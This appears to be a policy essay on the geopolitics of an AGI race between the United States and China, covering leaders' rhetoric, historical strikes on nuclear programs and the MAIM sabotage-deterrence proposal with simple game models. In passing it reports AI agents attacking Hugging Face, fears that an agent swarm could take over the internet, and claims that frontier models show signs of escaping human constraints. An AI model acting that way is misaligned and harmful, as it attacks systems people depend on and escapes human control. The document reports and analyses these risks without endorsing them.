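The bargain is harder to reach if each side thinks itself the safer developer. In Tan's model, a state that puts its own chance of safety at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 would deploy an AGI even if it were worth nothing, to keep its rival from going first. In this case, the prospect of a worse catastrophe speeds up the race, because it makes stopping the rival more valuable. Tan considers only deployment, but a state with the same beliefs would also have a reason to sabotage its rival. A smaller accident in one country could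 strengthen that reason in the other if its leaders took it as proof that their rival was careless, rather than that the technology was dangerous for everyone.

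## What do leaders say the prize is, and does it matter?

A government deciding whether to attack can rely only on its own estimate of the prize, so a badly wrong estimate may lead to a wrong decision.

In the two-period case, suppose a war would cost the two sides 2 in total. A should then wait if B's lead will be contestable, but A's leaders will attack if they believe the lead will bring B lasting dominance. The attack may surprise B, because B knows its lead will be contestable and thinks peace is easy to arrange. Leaders who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might make the opposite mistake and wait until they could no longer resist it.

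Public statements can change these estimates. If Chinese leaders hear that the United States expects AI to give it lasting dominance, they have more reason to launch a preventive attack. If they hear that Americans could not tolerate a Chinese lead, they may expect an American strike as Chinese laboratories catch up, which gives them a reason to preempt it.

### From Putin to Trump

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People who quote the remark often leave out that he also said nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead.

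American officials now describe the stakes in similar terms. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration began its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site, that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). Days later Trump dismissed warnings of an AI disaster with the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Bolt, *President Trump Isn't Buying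 the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026).

Executives and investors talk the same way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects many examples. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

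Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears both a Chinese lead and a loss of control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI progress because AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaves no better could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

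But Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate" democracies, for example with drones. Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Recent estimates put the American lead at about three to nine months, so the rest of that time would have to come from an agreement with China.

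These speakers do not all mean the same prize. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. On their view the prize is market share, which rivals can divide and a loser can win back, so it gives rivals little reason to bomb a data center. Bessent, by contrast, described a loss from which the United States would never recover. "Whoever wins AI, wins" fits either view, and a foreign intelligence analyst could not tell from it which one Trump holds.

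### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders usually describe AI in public as something for all countries to develop and control together. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was like a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand li in a day, and that it should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech, compares a steed without reins to a wild horse that has escaped its rider. Three days before the speech, the *People's Daily* ran a piece under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026) that urged countries to give up zero-sum thinking about AI.

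The strongest warning came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also complained that unnamed countries treat AI as a security tool and impose repeated export controls, eroding the trust that major powers need to cooperate on military AI.

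According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The forum post also cautions that the essay does not call for slowing down, that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

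On November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Like Qing Yuan, he described a loss that every country would suffer, which gives rivals a reason to cooperate. But Britain is not competing for first place, so he had less to give up than Trump or Xi would.

### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. In a Brookings commentary, Chan describes Chinese companies competing to make AI efficient, get people and businesses to adopt it, and build it into physical products. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In its five-year plan, released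 in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Several of China's best AI companies publish their model weights, which would be odd if the government expected those models to give one country control of the world.

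On the other side, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Zhou Li (周, 2026) wrote in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance") that every major country sees AI as crucial to seizing the "commanding heights" of the future. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. jacquesthibs adds that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and suggests that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

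A secret project would not appear in a published plan, and a government might choose adoption because it has too few advanced chips to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories. If a chip shortage is why China is holding back, it might start racing once it has enough chips.

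If Beijing is not racing, its reason matters even more for the risk of an attack. If it doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance, it has little motive to bomb an American laboratory. If it believes the winner would dominate but thinks it cannot win, an attack may look like the only way to avoid losing. Evidence that Beijing is holding back therefore suggests a more stable race, but it cannot show whether a crisis would be stable.

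### Research on race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh began this line of research in 2018 with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Talk of a race could make countries feel less secure and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was racing. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety or countries to fight, and winning it could give one group too much power.

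Ó hÉigeartaigh later argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, think some of those people believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. They compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with special access to information and something to gain from confrontation overstated foreign dangers.

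In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how technology companies used the story. One of them wrote the Transformer article, which summarizes the results:

- In 2018 Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.
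- OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, and at least once in every policy proposal.

These cases show that the story is useful to companies, but it may still be true, and the people telling it may believe it. The companies also disagreed about what the race required. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America wins by sharing its technology. The study's critics could fairly add that the Chinese government has its own interest in persuading foreigners that it is not racing.

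### Do the speakers mean it?

Leaders may be saying what they believe, or they may be speaking mainly to voters, legislators and investors at home. Their words may also create the beliefs they seem to describe, by persuading people at home or by alarming a rival into racing. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same speech, but they lead to different predictions.

| Reading of the rhetoric | Evidence that would support it |
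|---|---|
| It reveals beliefs | Officials make the same claims in private records and accept large costs to act on them |
| It serves audiences at home | The claims grow stronger before votes and contracts, and fade at summits |
| It creates beliefs | A rival's estimate of the prize rises after speeches, when no new capability or policy could explain the change |

The Biden administration's conduct suggests that its statements about the prize were sincere. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips, although this cost American companies sales. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation its journalists had with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China. By then many in Washington believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance.

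The Trump administration's conduct is harder to interpret. It allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange choice for a government that thought nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to develop its own. But the administration also tightened access to advanced chips in November.

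The Trump administration's words also changed with the occasion. ChinaTechNews.com noted that Trump aimed similar warnings largely at people who wanted to restrict data centers or slow AI, which suggests a domestic purpose. By October, Bessent was criticizing "alarmism" but accepting that more cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). On November 20, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent and Trump may have been tailoring their words to their audiences, but they may also have changed their minds or believed all along that AI was both a prize and a danger.

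Trump's exact wording deserves little weight. On October 8, he announced that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" (De La Garza, 2026, *Trump declares new 'enemy' of the White House*).

Private remarks are a better guide, but they can also be sales talk. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

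Leaders' financial interests don't show whether they are sincere, either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, but accepts that the concern may be genuine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay argued for a decisive American lead, later started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, which is consistent with both sincere belief and salesmanship.

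### Can talk of a race start one?

Transformer reports that when the AI Action Plan came out during the 2025 World AI Conference, a Chinese participant said its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Amodei's essay also drew criticism, which Sputnik covered in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with its own reasons to publicize the quarrel. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum writer argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and so makes the feared conflict more likely.

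Bauschard extends this argument from racing to striking. Amodei thinks an American lead would leave time for safety work, but Beijing might see the same lead as a shrinking chance to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

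Skeptics have two good replies. First, actions probably alarm Beijing more than speeches do. Qing Yuan blamed export controls for the loss of trust, and those would have hurt China whatever American officials had said. Second, Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, and Beijing still does not seem to be racing for superintelligence. If talk alone were enough to make China race, it should have done so by now. Rendall and colleagues claim only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

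Some hawks doubt that softer language would help. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed Trump's slogan and treated restraint as the greater danger. This position is coherent if China will race whenever it can, but then something else, such as secrecy or a shortage of chips, has to explain the evidence on Chinese aims.

American leaders' words can affect a rival's choices even if the rival is unsure they mean them. Suppose A thinks there is some chance that B will use its lead to dominate, cutting A's later chance of winning a war to 0.1, and otherwise expects that chance to stay at 0.5. The other numbers are the same as before. If the later stakes are 10, A will attack only if it is more than about 62 percent sure that B will dominate. If the stakes are 100, about 6 percent is enough. Doubts about B's sincerity therefore do little to prevent war when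 A expects a very large prize and small losses from fighting. If the two sides' losses from a war totaled 30 instead of 2, A would need to be about 76 percent sure even with stakes of 100.

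## Have states attacked to stop a rival's decisive weapon?

No government has attacked another to stop it from building AGI, so the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Several governments saw the bomb, like AI, as a permanent change in the balance of power, and building one takes years of work at large sites. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. But governments have planned attacks on nuclear programs far more often than they have launched them.

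Past attacks on nuclear programs are evidence about striking rather than racing, and more about preventive attack than preemption, since the attackers mostly feared what a rival would do years later. The closest equivalent to a winner-take-all prize in these cases is the loss a state expected once its rival had the bomb. If ease of attack matters most, we would expect states to attack the programs that were easiest to destroy, but if the prize matters most, we would expect them to attack the programs they feared most, even when the attack was unlikely to succeed.

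| Case | Believed stakes | Ease of attack | Result | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Large | Hard | No attack | Mostly ease of attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Disputed in Washington | Sites within reach, but a risk of war | No attack | The prize, weakly |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Large | Sites within reach, but China had the bomb | No attack | Neither |
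| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | National survival | Easy | Attack | Both |
| Israel, the United States and Syria, 2007 | Large for Israel, smaller for the United States | Easy for both | Only Israel attacked | The prize |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, from 2025 | Large | Harder than Iraq or Syria | Attack | Mostly the prize |

### Restraint toward the Soviet Union and China

The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program, although it was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It could expect to lose that monopoly, which under the prize explanation gave it a strong reason to attack. But it had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948 and knew little about where the Soviet facilities were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet test would most likely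 come in 1953.

The nuclear monopoly was also worth less than it looked. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and kept the blockade up for almost a year despite American efforts to end it. It was hardly worth fighting another world war to keep an advantage that could not reopen the roads to one city. American restraint still best fits the view that states attack when attack is easy, but the monopoly's limited value could explain part of it.

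Washington had more warning of China's program, knowing of it by 1959 and expecting a first test in 1963 or 1964, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). In a 1960 estimate, intelligence analysts warned that China's "revolutionary fervor" might lead it to misjudge risks. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the program or sending covert paramilitary teams, and they discussed preventive action with Taiwanese officials, according to declassified documents reported by the National Security Archive (2001). *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

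One American idea was to disguise an attack on China's nuclear facilities as an accident. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that the possibility of an "accidental drop" came up at a White House meeting in June 1963. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) found that the official published record leaves the passage out. How close Kennedy came to attacking is still in dispute. He told his envoy Averell Harriman to raise the Chinese program at talks in Moscow that summer. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, interpret this as an approach to the Soviets about joint political and perhaps military action. The historian Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind.

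The debate continued under President Johnson. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a strike. American officials also sounded out the Soviet Union about working together, but it was not interested.

Meanwhile the State Department argued that the stakes were small. In an October 1963 study, published by the National Security Archive, it wrote that a bomb would have "direct military value" for China in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. Robert Johnson, a planner in the department, concluded the following April that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. In September 1964 the president's advisers decided to let China test rather than start an unprovoked war. The advisers would reconsider attacking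 China's nuclear program if the two countries began fighting for some other reason. China exploded its first bomb in October.

The Diplomat's headline overstates the State Department's role. Fuhrmann thinks Washington held back partly because of the military costs, and the Soviet refusal must have weakened the hawks' case. But the Chinese sites did not become harder to hit between 1963 and 1964. By 1964, American officials had a better argument that the bomb would not let China dominate anyone, which gives the prize explanation some support.

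By 1969 China had also tested a hydrogen bomb, though its arsenal was small. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island on their border that March, Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if they did. Moscow was far stronger and deeply suspicious of its neighbor, so both explanations predict an attack. China agreed to border talks that autumn, which may have given the Soviet Union enough of what it wanted. Moscow may also have feared the few warheads that could survive, or a land war with the world's most populous country. If so, the expected cost of fighting would have deterred the attack, which the condition for preventive attack allows even when the prize is large.

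### When Israel and the United States attacked

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian jets had already bombed it in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but caused only minor damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the Israeli raid that if Israel had stood by, Iraq would have built several bombs and "this country and this people would have been lost". Osiraq was also an easy target, because Iraq's whole program depended on that one site and Iraq had no nuclear weapon with which to hit back. Either Israel's fear of an Iraqi bomb or the ease of the attack is enough to explain the raid.

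Syria's reactor at al Kibar is a better test because two governments considered attacking it in the same year. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush recalled in his memoir that "the Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat", but he refused because he expected a severe reaction to an attack without warning. Israel had the weaker air force, yet it bombed the reactor itself that September. Judged by ease of attack alone, the United States was the more likely attacker, but Israel had more to fear because it had fought several wars with Syria. Fuhrmann makes a similar comparison with Algeria, whose nuclear plants Israel left alone, partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war.

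Iran seemed a much less likely target. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought the press was exaggerating the chance of an attack. Israel and Iran had never fought directly, and Iran had spread out its nuclear program, probably after seeing what happened to Iraq and Syria. Iran might also have hidden some sites, and it had the experts to rebuild the program. Fuhrmann listed six facilities an attacker would probably need to destroy.

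Israel attacked Iran anyway in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, bombing three sites that included the enrichment plant Iran had dug into a mountain near Qom. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024, which removed one reason to expect restraint, and Israeli raids that October had damaged Iranian air defenses. Both the threat and the ease of attack had therefore increased. But Iran's nuclear program was still much harder to attack than a single reactor, so the decision to attack it is mostly evidence for the role of high stakes rather than ease of attack.

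After the raids, international inspectors could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, and in 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* had warned that air strikes may halt a program only temporarily, push it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Earlier raids had similar limits. In November 1943, Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway but delayed production by only a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some Iraqi facilities because the United States did not know they existed.

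One lasting effect of the attack on Osiraq was that France refused to give Iraq more nuclear help. An attack on an AI program might bring the attacker a similar benefit if the target bought its chips abroad and the attack scared its suppliers into ending sales.

### What separates the programs that states attack

Individual cases cannot show whether fear of a rival usually matters more than the cost of attacking it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically which features of a pair of countries made this more likely. Three stood out:

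- The two countries had fought each other before.
- The country building the bomb was highly autocratic.
- The two had very different foreign policy interests.

They found very little support for the rival explanations. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor worry about international condemnation seemed to hold states back, and states accepted substantial harm when they felt threatened enough. This favors the prize explanation in that what a state fears losing matters more than the harm it would suffer from attacking.

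Some of the cases seem to contradict this finding. The United States refrained from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because it feared the military consequences, although William Perry, then defense secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war". A diplomatic bargain ended that crisis for a time. Indira Gandhi approved plans to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called off the raid at the last minute because its officials feared condemnation abroad. These cases may be consistent with the statistics if threat leads states to consider an attack, while fear of the consequences weighs more heavily in the final decision. A data set that covers plans as well as raids may capture the influence of threat better than the influence of those fears.

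The attacks are also few, and most came during wars that had started for other reasons. By 2012 only two, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, had come in peacetime. The U.S. decision on China in September 1964 fits this pattern, because Washington ruled out starting a war over the bomb but left open bombing the program if it was already at war with China.

The three factors in the study also measure hostility more than the power of the weapon. An Algerian bomb would have been much like an Iraqi one, and nobody in Washington thought of bombing Britain's program in the early 1950s. The study shows that the same weapon frightens enemies more than friends, but it can't show how states would react to a technology they expected to be much more powerful than the bomb.

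### What would make an attack over AGI likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask when states might go to war to win AGI's benefits or deny them to a rival. Their study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later issued by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), is based on four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The last variable includes the fear that a stronger rival would make "excessive coercive demands" without going to war.

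The expected shift is hardest to judge between the United States and China. Their best models are a few months apart, a gap the laggard can hope to close. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reads the study as implying that attacks become less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because the state behind will think it has time. AI that rapidly improved itself would remove that time. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably let China notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough could surprise it.

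The next variable, effectiveness, is a reason for restraint. Israel had to destroy one reactor in 1981, and Iran had perhaps six important sites. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each of the two countries and argues that neither could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might need to hit only a few very large data centers if a training run depended on them.

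Both countries can answer with nuclear weapons, which is another reason not to attack. Moscow faced a much weaker Chinese arsenal in 1969 and still held back. Burdette and Demelash think that leaders might attack anyway if they expected a rival's AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, and if they thought they could do so without starting a general war. Leaders might see sabotage or a limited raid as that kind of attack.

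The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, which may make conflict look less inevitable. Fuhrmann and Kreps's factors suggest that American attitudes are more worrying than Chinese ones, because autocratic rivals alarm other states more and China is the autocracy. If the nuclear pattern held for AI, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to plan an attack.

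Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of war to be low. *Demonstrating Restraint* places them at the low end of a wide range of opinion and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, at the high end. Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

Simple models of a race usually give the laggard more reason to strike, but every peacetime raid on a nuclear program came from a state that already had the bomb, if one counts Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and Libya looked for partners to do the same after 1981, but neither attacked. The state that is ahead usually has better means of attack and less to fear from retaliation. It has also seen what the weapon can do. But the American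 nuclear monopoly, the largest of all, ended in 1949 without an attack.

Americans have begun to discuss such attacks openly. In 2026 the analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that in some circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including before China had finished it. Planners would have to weigh the risk that such strikes would lead to a general war.

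### The effect of what leaders believe

Burdette and Demelash find the danger of attack greatest when leaders expect AGI to transform the economy and give its owner a military edge no rival can match, and when they also think the change will come fast and whoever gets there first will stay ahead. A change of president could therefore turn a safe data center into a target. Kennedy and the State Department's planners drew opposite conclusions about how much China's nuclear program mattered.

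There is some direct evidence that beliefs about AGI work this way. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures, where doubts about intelligence reports would normally come up. But people who favor bold action may also be quicker to believe in first-mover advantages, and the participants were giving advice in an exercise, not deciding whether to attack.

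Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Making attacks less effective and more costly would lower the risk without changing anyone's beliefs. Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if AGI turns out to depend on enormous computing sites. Such measures may not prevent an attack, however. Iran dispersed and buried much of its nuclear program, which may have delayed an attack by years, but its enemies eventually struck.

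### Where the comparison breaks down

No case in the table involves two states that could each destroy the other. Every program that Israel or the United States bombed belonged to a country without nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they came nowhere near it. The Soviet Union's restraint toward China in 1969 is therefore the most relevant precedent, but it is a single case, and neither explanation predicts it.

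Nuclear programs also have recognizable milestones, such as a reactor starting up, a plant beginning to enrich uranium, or a bomb test. Israel could time its raid on al Kibar for the months before the reactor began to operate. IAPS sees no such milestone for superintelligence and thinks the size of the gap between rivals matters instead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise finds no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and questions whether intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. Governments made large errors even about the bomb, as with the Soviet test that came four years earlier than expected.

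Without a threshold, a government might keep postponing the decision because no single week would seem like the last chance to act. A nervous government might instead treat an ambiguous event, such as a new data center or a sudden silence from a rival's laboratories, as the sign it was waiting for.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how scholars compare the two technologies, notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. An attack on it would hit hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, and that harm and the outrage it would cause are reasons not to attack. Nuclear weapons also mainly let their owners deter attack, as the State Department had predicted for China. Rivals could tolerate that, because a state can deter its enemies without ruling them. If leaders came to believe that AGI would let its owner overcome deterrence, they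 would fear it more than US officials feared China's bomb in 1964, and past restraint would be a poor guide to what they might do.

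## Does deterrence by sabotage depend on how large the prize looks?

A state can stop a rival's project without attacking it if the rival expects an attack and gives the project up first. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI built on this idea in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage any bid for sole AI dominance, and named it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

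MAIM uses the threat of a strike to slow a race, so it involves some risk to crisis stability in return for race stability. The threat may fail when the prize is small, because a state has less reason to sabotage its rival, and also when the prize is very large, because the rival is reluctant to give up. The evidence on MAIM so far is mostly argument, along with a few games and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

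### How the threat would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is fairly easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware in buildings that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Most laboratories also have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project that tried to fix all these weaknesses at once would fall behind its rivals. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

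A threatened state would start low on an escalation ladder and climb only if its rival carried on. It might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers. The highest steps would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the rival a chance to stop and lets the saboteur find out whether a mild attack is enough.

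Hendrycks and Khoja describe several measures that they think would make deterrence by sabotage less dangerous. Governments would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and tie these red lines to particular security interests. They would avoid hardening data centers in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Over time, agreed checks would replace spying, such as location-reporting chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

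Oscar Delaney of IAPS, an AI policy institute, argues that supporters of MAIM should also want the United States to build data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would let China see what American projects were doing and stop them by hacking, which is less likely than bombing to start a war.

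### Three claims that have to hold together

Delaney also restates MAIM as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives rough odds for each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent). Either the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power.
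2. China will then act in ways that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might not see the danger in time. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* concedes that both states have less reason to sabotage if they are confident that the gap between them will stay small. The commenter even counts stealing a model as maiming because it narrows the gap, although it leaves the rival's project running.

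The second claim requires both a large prize and a feasible attack. China would have little reason to risk war if it expected to catch up by copying, or if it thought the Americans would quickly recover. Russia might be more tempted than China, because it cannot hope to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

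MAIM's supporters expect states to sabotage a rival's AI development out of fear that the rival will either lose control of its AI or become dominant. In the RAND exercises on responding to AGI, however, Predd and colleagues found that participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China were moved to recommend action against China's progress. Fear of losing the race seems to have mattered more to these participants than fear of a rival losing control.

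Delaney supports the third claim by arguing that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. If both countries survived as great powers, the United States would still achieve most of its aims. But a president might find it hard to submit openly to sabotage and might need to say that the country was slowing down for its own safety. China would probably have to slow down too. If it kept racing during a six-month American delay, it could turn a deficit of about three months into a lead, and Washington would probably escalate.

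A larger prize makes the first two claims more plausible and the third less plausible.

### A prize can be too small or too large

A simple example shows the two limits. State B can spend 1 on a bid for sole dominance that has a 0.5 chance of success. If the bid succeeds, state A loses as much as B wins. If B makes the bid, A can sabotage the project at a cost of 1. Sabotage destroys equipment worth 3 and lowers B's chance of success to 0.3, because rivals catch up while B rebuilds.

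A gains 0.2 times the prize by sabotaging B, so it will carry out its threat only if the prize is worth more than 5. A sabotaged bid is worth 4 less than 0.3 times the prize to B, so B will give up its bid only if the prize is worth less than about 13.

| Prize | B's gain if A does nothing | A's gain from sabotage, after retaliation | B's gain if A sabotages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.2 | −2.8 | A does not act, so B races |
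| 10 | 4 | 1 | −1 | A would act, so B gives up |
| 100 | 49 | 19 | 26 | A sabotages B, and B races anyway |

Deterrence works only in the middle row. When the prize is 100, the two states get both a race and a series of attacks.

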